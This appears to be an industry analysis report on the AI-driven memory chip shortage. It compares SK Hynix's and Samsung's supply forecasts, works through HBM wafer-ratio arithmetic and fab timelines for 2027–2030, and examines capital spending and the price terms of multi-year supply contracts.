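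In October management added that cloud providers' AI businesses were bringing in revenue, orders and paying users. The International Monetary Fund said the leading AI companies had been profitable so far, according to 冯. But it warned that weaker AI profits could cause AI companies' valuations to fall, and that debt, concentrated risk and circular financing would make the fall worse. Many buyers might then cut spending at once, and SK Hynix could no longer count on one buyer's orders to replace another's.

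Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive, expected the next downturn to be milder than earlier ones. According to Borecraft, Kwak argued in August that memory makers used to produce standard chips and hope to sell them, but now increasingly design and build AI memory for particular customers, which makes a large surplus less likely. The argument applies best to HBM. Server DDR5, which has driven most of the recent growth in DRAM revenue, is still largely a standard product. Custom chips are also hard to sell to anyone else if the original customer cancels.

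Delays in building data centres are another worry. By 28 October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9% that day. Investors feared that construction bottlenecks and poor returns would slow AI spending, according to Ganglani. Kim's figure for secured power partly answers this worry, because it suggests that cloud providers are preparing for many more data centres. But the providers still have to build and equip them, and they may be reserving more power than they will use because it is hard to get.

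A late data centre usually delays a memory order rather than cancelling it. Delays could therefore ease the shortage in 2027 or 2028 and make it worse in 2029 or 2030. They could also leave customers with memory they cannot yet install, and those customers would probably order less the following year.

SK Hynix expects sales of PCs and mobile devices to fall, partly because memory has become expensive and scarce, but it thinks growth in AI infrastructure will more than make up for the loss. Some of the lost demand should return when memory prices fall. PC makers that had cut SSD capacity, for example, could increase it again. This would slow the fall in prices, but PC and phone makers would be buying at prices well below what cloud providers pay now.

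## Samsung's case for tight supply in 2028

Samsung's forecast for 2028 depends mainly on how slowly memory makers can add output. SK Hynix's forecast depends on AI spending growing for four more years, whereas Samsung's only requires demand to stay high while new fabs are being built. Samsung said to expect little extra supply because memory makers' spending in 2027 will come too late to add output in 2028, and new generations of HBM will yield fewer bits per wafer.

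Samsung used the argument about factories to answer worries that the chip boom had peaked (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*). Those worries were largely about demand. Samsung's shares fell as investors questioned how resilient the technology boom was (The Irish Times, 2026, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening*). Slow supply growth only partly answers these worries, because a shortage can also end when customers buy less.

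### Why spending in 2027 comes too late

Samsung estimated that the industry's capital expenditure would rise sharply in 2027, thanks to good results in 2026. But it thought the increase would add little to bit production in 2028, because new fabs take a long time to start producing wafers, as 권 reports.

For money spent in January 2027 to add to the chips sold in 2028, it would have to lead to production in less than two years. For money spent in December 2027, the limit is about one year. A new fab usually takes longer than that, so the claim is plausible for new buildings.

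Samsung's case is weaker for machines that go into existing clean rooms, because makers can install them much faster than they can build new clean rooms. Some of these machines add no bits, though. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects Samsung's capacity for the vertical wiring that connects the dies in an HBM stack to rise from 180,000 to 280,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. This equipment lets Samsung turn more of its DRAM wafers into HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM needs three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of conventional DRAM, moving 100,000 wafers a month to HBM reduces bit output as much as closing a conventional line of about 67,000 wafers a month.

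Samsung's claim also covers only the increase in spending in 2027. Output in 2028 will depend more on what memory makers spent in 2025 and 2026, and Samsung alone planned to spend about 60% more in 2026 than in 2025. By Samsung's reasoning about lead times, some of that spending should start to add output in 2028. Samsung's argument rules out extra supply in 2028 from the 2027 increase, but it doesn't show how much will come from other sources.

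Those other sources can be large. Kim Jaejune of Samsung's memory business expected the company's DRAM shipments to grow by 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026 alone, according to the transcript in 东方财富网. That growth would come from capacity Samsung had already paid for, better yields or chips from stock, rather than from spending in 2027.

### How HBM reduces total output

Samsung's second reason is that it expects the HBM wafer ratio to rise. This ratio is the wafer area needed for a gigabyte of HBM divided by the area needed for a gigabyte of conventional DRAM. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to raise it because their dies are larger than the previous generation's and have many more metal layers.

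As a hypothetical example, suppose a maker processes 100 wafers, each of which would yield one unit of memory if it carried conventional DRAM, and uses 25 of them for HBM. At a ratio of 3, the conventional wafers yield 75 units and the HBM wafers yield 25 ÷ 3, or about 8.3, for a total of 83.3. At a ratio of 4, the HBM wafers yield only 6.3 units and the total falls to 81.3, which is about 2.5% fewer bits from the same number of wafers.

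If a share *s* of the wafers goes to HBM and the ratio is *r*, output is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*r* times what it would be if all the wafers made conventional DRAM.

| Share of wafers used for HBM | Total bits at a ratio of 3 | Total bits at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| 25% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| 30% | 80.0% | 77.5% |

HBM's share of wafers matters more here than the ratio does. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) reports that Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expected HBM to take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20% in 2026. If the ratio stayed at 3, that increase would reduce the bits from a given number of wafers by about 7.7%, three times the loss in the first example.

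卜 overestimates the loss of conventional DRAM in suggesting that it could be two to three times the change in HBM's share. If the number of wafers stays the same and conventional DRAM's share of them falls from 80% to 70%, its output falls by an eighth whatever the ratio, which only determines how much HBM the maker gets in return.

The example with a quarter of wafers on HBM also assumes that the maker accepts lower HBM output when the ratio rises. A maker that has promised its customers a fixed amount cannot cut its HBM output. To produce the same 8.3 units of HBM at a ratio of 4, it would need a third of its wafers instead of a quarter. That would leave only 66.7 units of conventional DRAM, and total output would fall by 10%. A higher ratio could thus reduce total output by anywhere from 2.5% to 10%, depending on how much HBM the maker has to deliver.

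Even 10% is well below the roughly 25% growth in DRAM supply that SK Hynix expected for 2027. The ratio will also rise over several years as new products replace old ones, so supply will still grow, but more slowly.

### How high the ratio is

Most published estimates are close to 3. Micron's estimate in June 2024 was about 3 for HBM3E compared with DDR5, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Two years later, Micron executive Manish Bhatia said it was more than 3 and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). TrendForce estimated 3 to 4 in November 2026, according to Sean.

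One can also calculate the ratio from shares of wafers and bits. TrendForce estimated in June 2026 that HBM would take 22% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers by the end of the year but account for 9% of their DRAM bits, according to Silicon Almanac. At those shares, HBM would use about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as conventional DRAM, or (22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91). Because TrendForce rounded both shares, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.1.

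HBM needs more silicon than DDR5 because it has to move data much faster. One HBM3E die can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. Each DRAM die contains banks, which are blocks of memory cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. Running so many banks in parallel takes extra wiring for data and power, and the vertical connections between layers also take up space.

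Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, explained this at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Sreeramaneni said the gap was "definitely not getting better" when asked whether newer products were narrowing it. This supports Samsung's claim about the direction of the ratio. Micron also sells HBM and benefits when customers expect it to be scarce, but its explanation follows from the design of the chips.

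It is less clear how fast the ratio is rising. Sreeramaneni still put it at roughly 3, the figure Micron gave in 2024, and traced that figure to HBM3E, so the ratio for HBM4 may already be higher. Samsung gave no figure for HBM4E or HBM5, so the example uses a ratio of 4, the top of TrendForce's current range.

HBM4E's schedule fits Samsung's forecast better than HBM5's does. Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half, so 2028 should be the first full year of high output. HBM5 is the next generation and will probably affect supply more after 2028 than during it.

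Metal layers, the levels of wiring above the memory cells, also limit output. The fab has to deposit, pattern and etch material for each layer, so a wafer with more layers takes more machine time, and the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month. A ratio based only on area does not include this loss.

Prices could limit how far makers shift to HBM. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean. Counterpoint's average for all DRAM was already $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. If a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of other DRAM, HBM would have to sell for about $5.70 per gigabit to match the revenue per wafer of other DRAM at that price. Tom's Hardware puts HBM's price per bit at about five times DDR5's, but that multiple seems to predate the rise in conventional DRAM prices.

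Makers thus have a financial reason to keep using wafers for conventional DRAM once they have met their HBM contracts. If they do, total bit output will fall less than Kim Taewoo's 30% share implies, but HBM will be scarcer.

### Samsung's view of demand

Samsung described demand in detail only for 2027. Kim Jaejune told investors that large cloud providers would add data centres and that leading AI developers would build their own, according to 东方财富网. Some of the developers' orders may replace orders from cloud providers, since a developer with its own data centre needs to rent less capacity.

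Personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual users, had already increased demand for NAND. Many of them run in the cloud and store data there, so customers asked Samsung for much more QLC flash, which fits more data on a chip by storing four bits in each cell. Kim said demand was growing faster than capacity even though Samsung had tried to raise production. Chinese cloud providers cut their SSD orders in November, which suggests that not all customers shared this need.

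Samsung expected weaker demand for phones and PCs in 2027 and planned to adjust its mix of products. A weak phone market would therefore not necessarily end the shortage, because Samsung could use some of its phone and PC capacity to make server memory, but only while AI customers wanted the extra chips.

Samsung was more definite about HBM than about any other part of its 2027 output. It had sold the whole year's supply at its target prices, and its main customers were still asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*. HBM makes up only about a tenth of DRAM bits, so these sales are weak evidence of demand for other memory. But they commit Samsung to using many wafers for HBM, which leaves fewer for everything else.

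Requests that Samsung cannot meet in 2027 could add to demand in 2028. A cloud provider that gets only part of the memory it wants may postpone some servers and order the remaining memory a year later. Supply would then have to cover the backlog as well as new demand, so the market could stay tight even if new demand stopped growing. But the backlog may be smaller than the unmet requests suggest, because some customers request the same chips from several suppliers, and a company that cancels a data centre will no longer need the memory for it.

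For 2028, Samsung cited market research firms and gave no demand forecast of its own. Its case therefore depends on AI customers still wanting at least as much memory as suppliers can make.

### Long-term agreements

By late October Samsung had signed multi-year contracts with ten large customers. It was negotiating with ten more, and some of those talks were nearly complete, according to 박 and 박 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*. Phone, car and network companies had joined data-centre operators in making such agreements, 권 reports.

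Samsung's existing customers asked for longer contracts and larger volumes more often than it had expected, but it had little spare supply to offer them. These requests are better evidence of demand than ordinary enquiries, because a customer that signs is committed for several years. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, described the agreements as binding.

Samsung's ten signed contracts may differ in size, so the number of customers doesn't show how much of its output it has sold. The two companies' coverage is hard to compare because SK Hynix disclosed that its contracts covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, while Samsung gave only its target of 60–70% of capacity by 2030.

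Samsung must expect large customers to want guaranteed memory in 2030, because it expects to reach the target. That is some evidence that it doesn't foresee a collapse in AI demand soon after 2028, but not that it expects a shortage in 2030, since memory makers also sign these contracts to reduce the risk of investing in new capacity, as 박 and 박 explain.

### What the argument implies for 2029

If lead times make memory makers' extra spending in 2027 too late to add many bits in 2028, as Samsung argues, much of that spending should add bits in 2029 or later. This is an inference from Samsung's argument, since the company gave no forecast for those years.

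Samsung expected spending to rise across the industry, so several makers may finish new capacity at about the same time, as they did in earlier memory cycles. The lead time for new capacity supports Samsung's forecast for 2028 but makes 2029 and 2030 harder to predict.

A higher HBM wafer ratio would absorb some of the new capacity. In the example above, if the ratio rose from 3 to 4 and the maker kept its HBM output constant, it would need about 8% more wafers, all used for conventional DRAM, to restore its total output. New fabs could add more than that over two or three years. The shortage would continue only if demand grew enough to use the rest, as SK Hynix expects.

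## Factory plans and when they will add supply

Few large memory fabs will open before 2029, and most of those will still be having machines installed in 2028. Samsung's forecast of tight supply in 2028 fits these plans well. The plans are a weaker guide to supply in 2030, because Samsung and SK Hynix are constructing buildings early and will decide later how fast to equip them.

### The calendar

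The table lists the event as well as the date, because a clean room can open most of a year before it produces its first finished wafers. Companies rarely say when a fab will reach full output, so for three of SK Hynix's fabs the table gives the date when the company expects to finish investing.

| Site | Owner | Product | Planned start | Full output | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitakami Fab2, Japan | Kioxia | NAND | Running since September 2025 | Not given | September 2025 |
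| Cheongju M15X | SK Hynix | DRAM, including HBM | Running | End of 2026 | October 2026 |
| Boise, first new fab | Micron | DRAM | First wafers mid-2027 | Not given | December 2025 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | DRAM | Second half of 2027 | Not given | January 2026 |
| Shanghai | CXMT | DRAM | 2027 | Not given | Early 2026 |
| Wuhan, third fab | YMTC | NAND, some DRAM | 2027 | Not given | Early 2026 |
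| Yongin Y1 | SK Hynix | DRAM, including HBM | First wafers in fourth quarter of 2027 | Investment in building to end of 2030 | November 2026 |
| Pyeongtaek P5, first line | Samsung | DRAM, including HBM | 2028 | Not given | September 2026 |
| West Lafayette, Indiana | SK Hynix | HBM packaging | Second half of 2028 | Not given | August 2026 |
| Singapore | Micron | NAND | Second half of 2028 | Not given | January 2026 |
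| Boise, second new fab | Micron | DRAM | End of 2028 | Not given | December 2025 |
| Cheongju M17 | SK Hynix | NAND | First clean room December 2028 | Investment to April 2031 | August 2026 |
| Yongin Y2 | SK Hynix | DRAM, including HBM | First clean room June 2029 | Investment to October 2031 | August 2026 |
| Yongin national complex, first fab | Samsung | Probably memory | October 2029 | Not given | October 2026 |
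| New York | Micron | DRAM | 2030 | Not given | December 2025 |

The dates for Micron, Kioxia and the two Chinese companies are older than the Korean ones. These companies have probably changed some of them since.

### SK Hynix's fabs

M15X, in Cheongju, shows how long a new fab takes to reach full capacity. SK Hynix announced the project in April 2024, at a cost of more than 20 trillion won, and planned to finish the building in November 2025. By October 2025 it had opened the fab early, after what it called two years of construction, and had begun to move in machines, Asiae reported. It expects to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's transcript of its October call. On that schedule, equipping the fab will have taken about 14 months on top of construction. The fab's first full year at capacity will be 2027, so it should account for part of that year's growth in supply.

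The next fab is Y1, the first of four that SK Hynix plans in Yongin, south of Seoul. Its first section was 85.58% complete by early November, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). SK Hynix will open the first clean room in February 2027 but won't ship the first production wafers until the fourth quarter, eight to ten months later.

Y1 will add almost nothing to sales in 2027. If its first clean room fills up as quickly as M15X, it will reach full output in the spring of 2028, though a new site may well take longer.

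That clean room is also only one of six. SK Hynix announced in February 2026 that Y1 would have two building shells with six clean rooms, and that it would invest in them until the end of 2030. It aims to complete the fab's second stage in June 2028. If that stage also takes eight to ten months to produce its first wafers, they will come in early 2029.

*SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026) reported that SK Hynix's board approved the money for two more fabs in August 2026. M17 in Cheongju will make NAND. The company will break ground there in February 2027 and open the first clean room 22 months later, which it considers fast and which is possible because it already has the land, power and water. Y2, the second Yongin fab, will make DRAM, including HBM. Construction will begin in July 2027, and the first clean room will open in June 2029.

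If the interval is the same as at Y1, M17 would produce its first wafers between August and October 2029, and Y2 between February and April 2030. In that case, none of the DRAM capacity that the board approved in August would reach customers before 2030.

The Indiana plant will stack and assemble dies that SK Hynix makes in South Korea, according to *SK하이닉스, 미국 1호 생산기지 첫 삽…현지 패키징으로 경쟁우위 확보* (이, 2026). It will not add any DRAM wafers. The plant will cost about $4 billion and should start mass production of HBM in the second half of 2028. It will increase HBM supply only if packaging is the bottleneck then.

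SK Hynix's largest figure, 1,100 trillion won, covers spending at three South Korean sites over the coming decades. The company announced the plan in June and said it would finish the Yongin fabs in 2033, 12 years early. It warned that even this would not meet the AI memory demand it projected, according to Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. Much of the money will go into fabs that open after 2030.

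### Samsung's fabs

Samsung's next large memory fab is P5, the fifth at its Pyeongtaek site. The first line will make DRAM and HBM, and Samsung aims to start production in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026). Samsung has been discussing with suppliers whether they can start installing machines in May or June 2027 rather than in the third quarter. It has offered to take delivery in the first quarter and store the machines elsewhere.

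If P5 takes eight to ten months to go from the first machines to the first wafers, production will start between January and April 2028. At M15X's pace, the line would be full by that summer. P5 could add a useful amount of DRAM in the second half of 2028 if Samsung gets its machines on time.

The timing of machine orders for Samsung's P5 factory casts doubt on its argument that higher spending in 2027 will add little output in 2028. *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026) reported in July that Samsung would soon order more than 10 trillion won of machines for P5. But *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026) forecasts that orders for the main machines will begin in earnest in April or May 2027 at the earliest. If so, Samsung will probably pay for many of them in 2027 and use them to make chips in 2028.

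Samsung's plans for the rest of P5 are less definite. In September the company was considering a second line for NAND, according to 东方财富网. It is also building another factory, P5-2, to the same design to save planning time, according to 박.

Samsung's other big project is a 360 trillion won complex in Yongin, separate from SK Hynix's. Samsung aims to start the first fab there in October 2029, according to *삼성 360조 용인 반도체 단지 '첫삽'···2029년 첫 팹 가동* (이, 2026). In July, The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026) reported that this was one to two years earlier than planned. A Reuters source attributed the change to demand for memory, according to TechNews' *拚 AI 晶片需求，三星龍仁晶圓廠擬提早至 2029 年運作* (2026). The complex's name still refers to "system semiconductors", meaning processors and other logic chips, so it is uncertain how much memory the first fab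 will make. In any case, an October start would add very little supply in 2029.

### Micron, Kioxia and the Chinese makers

Micron may get new DRAM fabs running slightly sooner than Samsung. It told investors in December 2025 that its first new fab in Boise, Idaho, would produce wafers in mid-2027 and that a second would be operating by the end of 2028. Its New York site will not add supply until 2030.

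In January 2026 Micron also signed a letter of intent to buy a plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion. The plant already had a clean room, so Micron could skip construction and expected significant DRAM output in the second half of 2027. Few such buildings come up for sale, so other makers cannot easily do the same.

NAND supply could catch up with demand before DRAM supply does. Kioxia opened its second NAND fab in Kitakami, Japan, in September 2025, and NAND makers depend less on new buildings than DRAM makers do because they can add layers of cells to each chip. SK Hynix plans to use its 321-layer process for more than half of its South Korean NAND capacity by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网.

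Nikkei reported in early 2026 that CXMT was preparing a large fab in Shanghai and YMTC a third one in Wuhan, both for production in 2027. YMTC intended to use part of its fab for DRAM. American export controls restrict the machines that Chinese companies can buy for advanced memory, so their plans are less certain than those of the Korean companies.

CXMT is still too small to end the shortage by itself. If its share of the world's DRAM bits is close to its 9% share of revenue, it would have to increase output by a third to raise world supply by 3%. But it can ease the shortage without selling to Nvidia, because when a Chinese phone maker buys DRAM from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has more capacity left for server memory.

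### Shortages of machines and clean rooms

Chipmaking machines may arrive late even if the buildings are finished on time. People in the industry told the Korean newspaper ETNews in September that delivery times for key parts of these machines had more than doubled. According to Eastmoney (东方财富网), one equipment industry official expected the parts shortage to delay fab investment worldwide, including Samsung's in Pyeongtaek and SK Hynix's in Yongin.

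Memory makers also compete for machines with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors. In July TSMC expected to buy 1.9 times as many machines in 2026 as it had estimated at the end of 2025. The AI boom thus increases demand for memory while making it harder to equip memory fabs.

Clean-room space is the more immediate limit. SK Hynix began ordering some of the main machines for Y1 in October 2026, but it can't install them until the first clean room opens in February. Builders are also busy. Samsung's construction affiliate, Samsung C&T, has been leaving ordinary buildings to other contractors to concentrate on fabs, according to 박.

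Delays would make a shortage in 2028 more likely and move some of the new supply into 2029 and 2030, when M17, Y2 and Samsung's Yongin fab are due to open.

### Why more fabs do not mean proportionally more bits

SK Hynix argued on its October call that a new fab does not raise supply in proportion to its size. Memory makers used to get much of their supply growth by shrinking circuits to fit more bits on each wafer, but Kim Woo-hyun said this is becoming harder (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*). Kim added that the new fabs would also provide space for switching to new processes and making more high-value products, so only part of the investment is meant to increase capacity.

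Output in bits is the number of wafers multiplied by the bits on each wafer. If a maker processes 15% more wafers and a finer process puts 10% more bits on each, its output grows by 26.5%. If the finer process adds only 3%, growth falls to 18.5%. If HBM, which needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as other DRAM, also rises from 20% to 30% of wafers, growth falls to about 9%.

A new fab can still add a lot of memory quickly, even though a maker needs more buildings than before for the same growth. SK Hynix expected its DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in the last quarter of 2026 alone, and attributed this to a finer process and rising output at M15X.

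The demand forecast SK Hynix used to justify M17 and Y2 was also lower than one might expect. According to Song, the company cited a projection by the research firm Omdia that demand for DRAM and NAND will each grow 19% a year from 2025 to 2030. At that rate, demand in 2030 would be about 2.4 times its 2025 level.

If DRAM supply grew by 25% in both 2026 and 2027, it would need to grow by about 15% a year after that to reach 2.4 times its 2025 level by 2030. If it grew by only 10% in 2026, which may be closer to the truth, it would need to grow by about 20% a year after 2027. Neither rate looks impossible with so many fabs opening. But supply was already short at the end of 2025, so it has to grow faster than demand to catch up. Omdia may also have counted only the demand that suppliers could meet, as SK Hynix did in its forecast for 2027.

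Most growth in 2027 will have to come from M15X, finer processes and better use of existing lines. Y1, P5 and Micron's first Boise fab should all add DRAM in 2028, though none is likely to run at full capacity for the whole year. These dates allow moderate growth before 2029, but not the sudden jump in output that ended earlier shortages. Supply could catch up in 2028 only if demand were much weaker than the two companies expect.

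### What the two companies are spending

Samsung plans to spend about twice as much as SK Hynix in 2026, but its total includes displays and contract chipmaking as well as memory.

| | 2025, trillion won | 2026 plan, trillion won | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, whole company | 52.7 | 84.4 | 60% |
| Samsung, chip division | 47.5 | 76.8 | 62% |
| SK Hynix | About 30 | "High 40s" | About 60% |

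Samsung's 2026 figures come from 东方财富网's transcript of its October call, and its 2025 figures are calculated from the increases Samsung gave. SK Hynix gave its range in July (Song and Choi, 2026, *Investment to Reach the High 40 Trillion Won Range This Year*). In October, Ganglani reported that SK Hynix would spend "at least 40 trillion won". The two statements are compatible, but a reader who sees only the later one might think SK Hynix's spending was growing half as fast as Samsung's.

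Samsung did not say how much of the 76.8 trillion won would go to memory. Its chip division has also started installing machines in a contract chipmaking fab in Taylor, Texas, and 권 reports that it is considering building more contract capacity. If SK Hynix spends 48 trillion won, Samsung will spend more on memory unless its other chip businesses take more than about 29 trillion. Samsung probably spends more on memory, but by much less than the difference between the two headline figures.

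Samsung's spending has also sped up during the year. It spent 56.9 trillion won in the first nine months, including 29 trillion in the third quarter. That leaves 27.5 trillion for the fourth quarter, so about two-thirds of the year's total falls in the second half. According to Samsung's quarterly filing, 93% of the nine-month total went to chips (이, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 시설투자 57조…93% 반도체에 집행*). If Samsung continued at its second-half pace, it would spend about 113 trillion won in 2027.

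SK Hynix said, without giving a figure, that its capital expenditure would be clearly higher in 2027 because of new machines, Y1 and construction at home and abroad. TrendForce noted that the company's long-standing rule is to keep this spending at around the mid-30s percent of sales, averaged over three years. If sales in the last quarter of 2026 match the third, sales for the year will total about 341 trillion won, and capital expenditure in the high 40 trillions of won will be only about 14% of that.

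The rule would allow SK Hynix to spend far more. If 2027 sales only matched those of 2026, 35% of the three-year average would be at least 80 trillion won, even without counting 2025 sales. SK Hynix also had 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of September. It therefore has the money to build faster, and its main limits are clean rooms, machines and its own caution about a future glut.

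### Building in phases

To limit the risk of a glut, SK Hynix plans to finish the building shells early, open the clean rooms one at a time and install machines as demand appears. Kim Woo-hyun said the company would prepare basic infrastructure ahead of demand but adjust the steps that lead to actual supply, according to 정 and 황. Samsung said on its own call that it would similarly secure clean rooms first and bring in machines flexibly, 박 reports.

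This method lets a maker delay buying the machines, which are the largest expense. SK Hynix put the cost of Y1's two shells and six clean rooms at about 31 trillion won, or roughly 5 trillion per clean room, without the machines. Samsung's machines for a single line at P5 will cost more than 10 trillion won. The two companies' lines may differ in size, but an empty clean room clearly costs much less than an equipped one.

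An empty shell also shortens the lead time. A maker starting from bare ground needs about three years to reach full output, judging by M15X, while one with a finished clean room needs little more than a year. If demand stays high, phased building should therefore add supply sooner than waiting to start construction would.

The same method can prolong a shortage. A company may leave a finished clean room empty to keep prices high. It could describe this as caution about demand, and customers would find it hard to prove otherwise.

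This strategy is risky for a single company. If SK Hynix held off installing machines while Samsung and Micron kept installing theirs, prices would fall anyway and SK Hynix would lose market share. Waiting would be profitable only if the other large makers also waited. They would not need an agreement, since each can watch the others' building sites and earnings calls. But CXMT and YMTC would still have good reasons to expand.

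So far the Korean companies have acted as if they want more supply quickly. SK Hynix moved the opening of Y1's first clean room from May 2027 to February 2027 and sped up production at M15X. Samsung has been trying to get machines for P5 before it has room for them. Neither company is known to have left a finished clean room empty during this shortage.

Building factories in phases can prevent a glut only if makers can stop in time. Machines now take so long to arrive that companies must order them well before they know how much memory customers will want. Machines that Samsung and SK Hynix order during 2027 could still be coming into use in late 2028, even if AI spending has started to fall by then. Long-term agreements also commit both companies to supplying set volumes.

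The companies' main choice will probably come in 2028 and 2029, when P5-2, M17 and Y1's later clean rooms are ready for machines. Leaving that space empty will prolong the shortage if prices are still rising and machines are available, but it will help avoid a glut if prices and orders are already falling.

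## What each company gains from its forecast

SK Hynix and Samsung were both negotiating multi-year supply contracts when they gave their October forecasts, and customers sign these more readily if they expect memory to stay scarce. Shareholders of both companies also gain if investors believe current profits will last. These interests are a good reason to check the forecasts against orders and factory plans, but a seller who profits from a shortage can still be right about its length. They also explain little of the difference between 2030 and 2028, because Samsung gains almost as much from a long shortage as SK Hynix does.

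### Customers, investors and rivals

A cloud provider that expects plenty of memory in 2029 has reason to sign a short contract or wait for prices to fall. If it expects a shortage through 2030, it may accept a five-year commitment and a minimum price, because it would otherwise have to compete for whatever memory the makers had left.

Investors care how long the shortage will last because a company's value depends on how many years of profit they expect. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter was 83.3 trillion won, a rate of about 333 trillion a year. Based on its share prices and share count, the stock market valued the company at very roughly 1,000 trillion won at the end of October, or three years of operating profit at that rate. Investors evidently didn't expect such profits to last long. If they came to expect even one or two more years of shortage, the shares could rise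 a great deal.

A forecast of a long shortage also has drawbacks for the company that makes it. It encourages rivals to build new fabs, since they can expect to find buyers for the output. Smaller makers are already profiting from the gap that the big three have left in older types of DRAM. The Taiwanese company Nanya increased its revenue by 59.9% in the third quarter, according to the TrendForce figures that 박 reports. Customers who expect years of high prices also have more reason to redesign their products to use less memory.

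SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, warns that dividing scarce supply among customers could damage relationships and bring political, legal and regulatory scrutiny. A memory maker might want its customers to expect a long shortage and its rivals to expect a short one, but both hear the same forecast on its earnings calls.

### What the contracts contain

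Until recently, memory makers used the term "long-term agreement" for much weaker deals. 박 reports that Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told an investor forum in August 2026 that the old agreements lasted only 12 months and did not bind the customer to buy. Mehrotra compared them to a handshake.

The new contracts usually run for about five years. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports that they fix volumes more firmly than prices, which the parties renegotiate within limits every year or half-year. The three largest makers have disclosed different amounts of detail about them.

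| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years | Five years, with the end date moved back a year each year | Most run to the end of 2030 |
| Price | Follows the market within an agreed range | Floor for general-purpose products | Mostly a floor and a ceiling |
| Security for the seller | Deposits | Prepayments | Prepayments, and payment due even if the customer takes no chips |
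| Signed | 14 customers by October | 10 customers by October | 16 contracts by July |

*SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권, 2026) quotes SK Hynix's description of its prices from the October call. The company said that terms varied by customer and product, and that it was already discussing extensions with some customers. It has not published the limits of the price range or the size of the deposits.

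In July, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relayed a Digitimes report that SK Hynix's recent contracts had no price ceiling, unlike those of its competitors. An "agreed range" normally has an upper limit, so the two descriptions seem to conflict. They could both be accurate if only some customers accepted contracts without a ceiling. SK Hynix raised its average DRAM price more than Samsung or Micron in the third quarter, which would fit looser ceilings, but differences in their products could also explain it.

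Samsung gave most of the details of its contracts in July. Kim Jaejune of its memory business said it had signed with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing with five AI customers. Those AI customers are probably the other half of the ten Samsung announced in October. By July, Samsung had received about a quarter of the agreed prepayments. It did not give the total or name the customers. If Digitimes was right that only SK Hynix's contracts had no maximum price, Samsung's contracts set both a minimum and a maximum.

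### How a price range divides the risk

In an invented example, a cloud provider agrees to buy 100 units of memory a year for five years at the market price, but never for less than $70 or more than $130 a unit. The market price is $100 when it signs.

| Market price later | Price with a floor and a ceiling | Result for the year, compared with the market | Price with a floor only |
|---|---|---|---|
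| $200 | $130 | Buyer saves $7,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $100 | No difference | $100 |
| $40 | $70 | Seller receives an extra $3,000 | $70 |

The price ceiling protects the buyer if the shortage gets worse, and the floor protects the seller if the shortage turns into a glut. With a floor but no ceiling, the seller keeps the whole gain from a price rise and is still protected against a fall. A buyer would accept such terms only if it badly needed the volume.

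Contract terms therefore offer a clue to what a seller expects. A maker certain of a shortage through 2030 would resist a price ceiling and have little use for a price floor. SK Hynix's reported refusal to set ceilings fits its forecast. But the floors and deposits in the industry's contracts protect makers against a glut, so the makers evidently think one is possible before the contracts end. This evidence is weak, because customers short of memory will grant a floor for little in return, and even a confident seller would take it.

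The floor is only useful if the buyer keeps to the contract. Suppose the market price falls to $40 with two years left. The buyer would save $3,000 a year by leaving, or $6,000 in all. A $2,000 deposit would not be enough to prevent that, so the seller would have to rely on the courts or on the buyer's wish to keep a good supplier.

Much of the value of Micron's contracts depends on enforcement. Fourteen of them have a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, but the cash deposits for all 16 total $18 billion. Mehrotra said that the contracts have no exit clause, and that even the floor prices would give Micron a gross margin well above any past peak. In a deep slump, honouring those prices would cost a customer far more than its deposit, so it would have a strong reason to ask for new terms.

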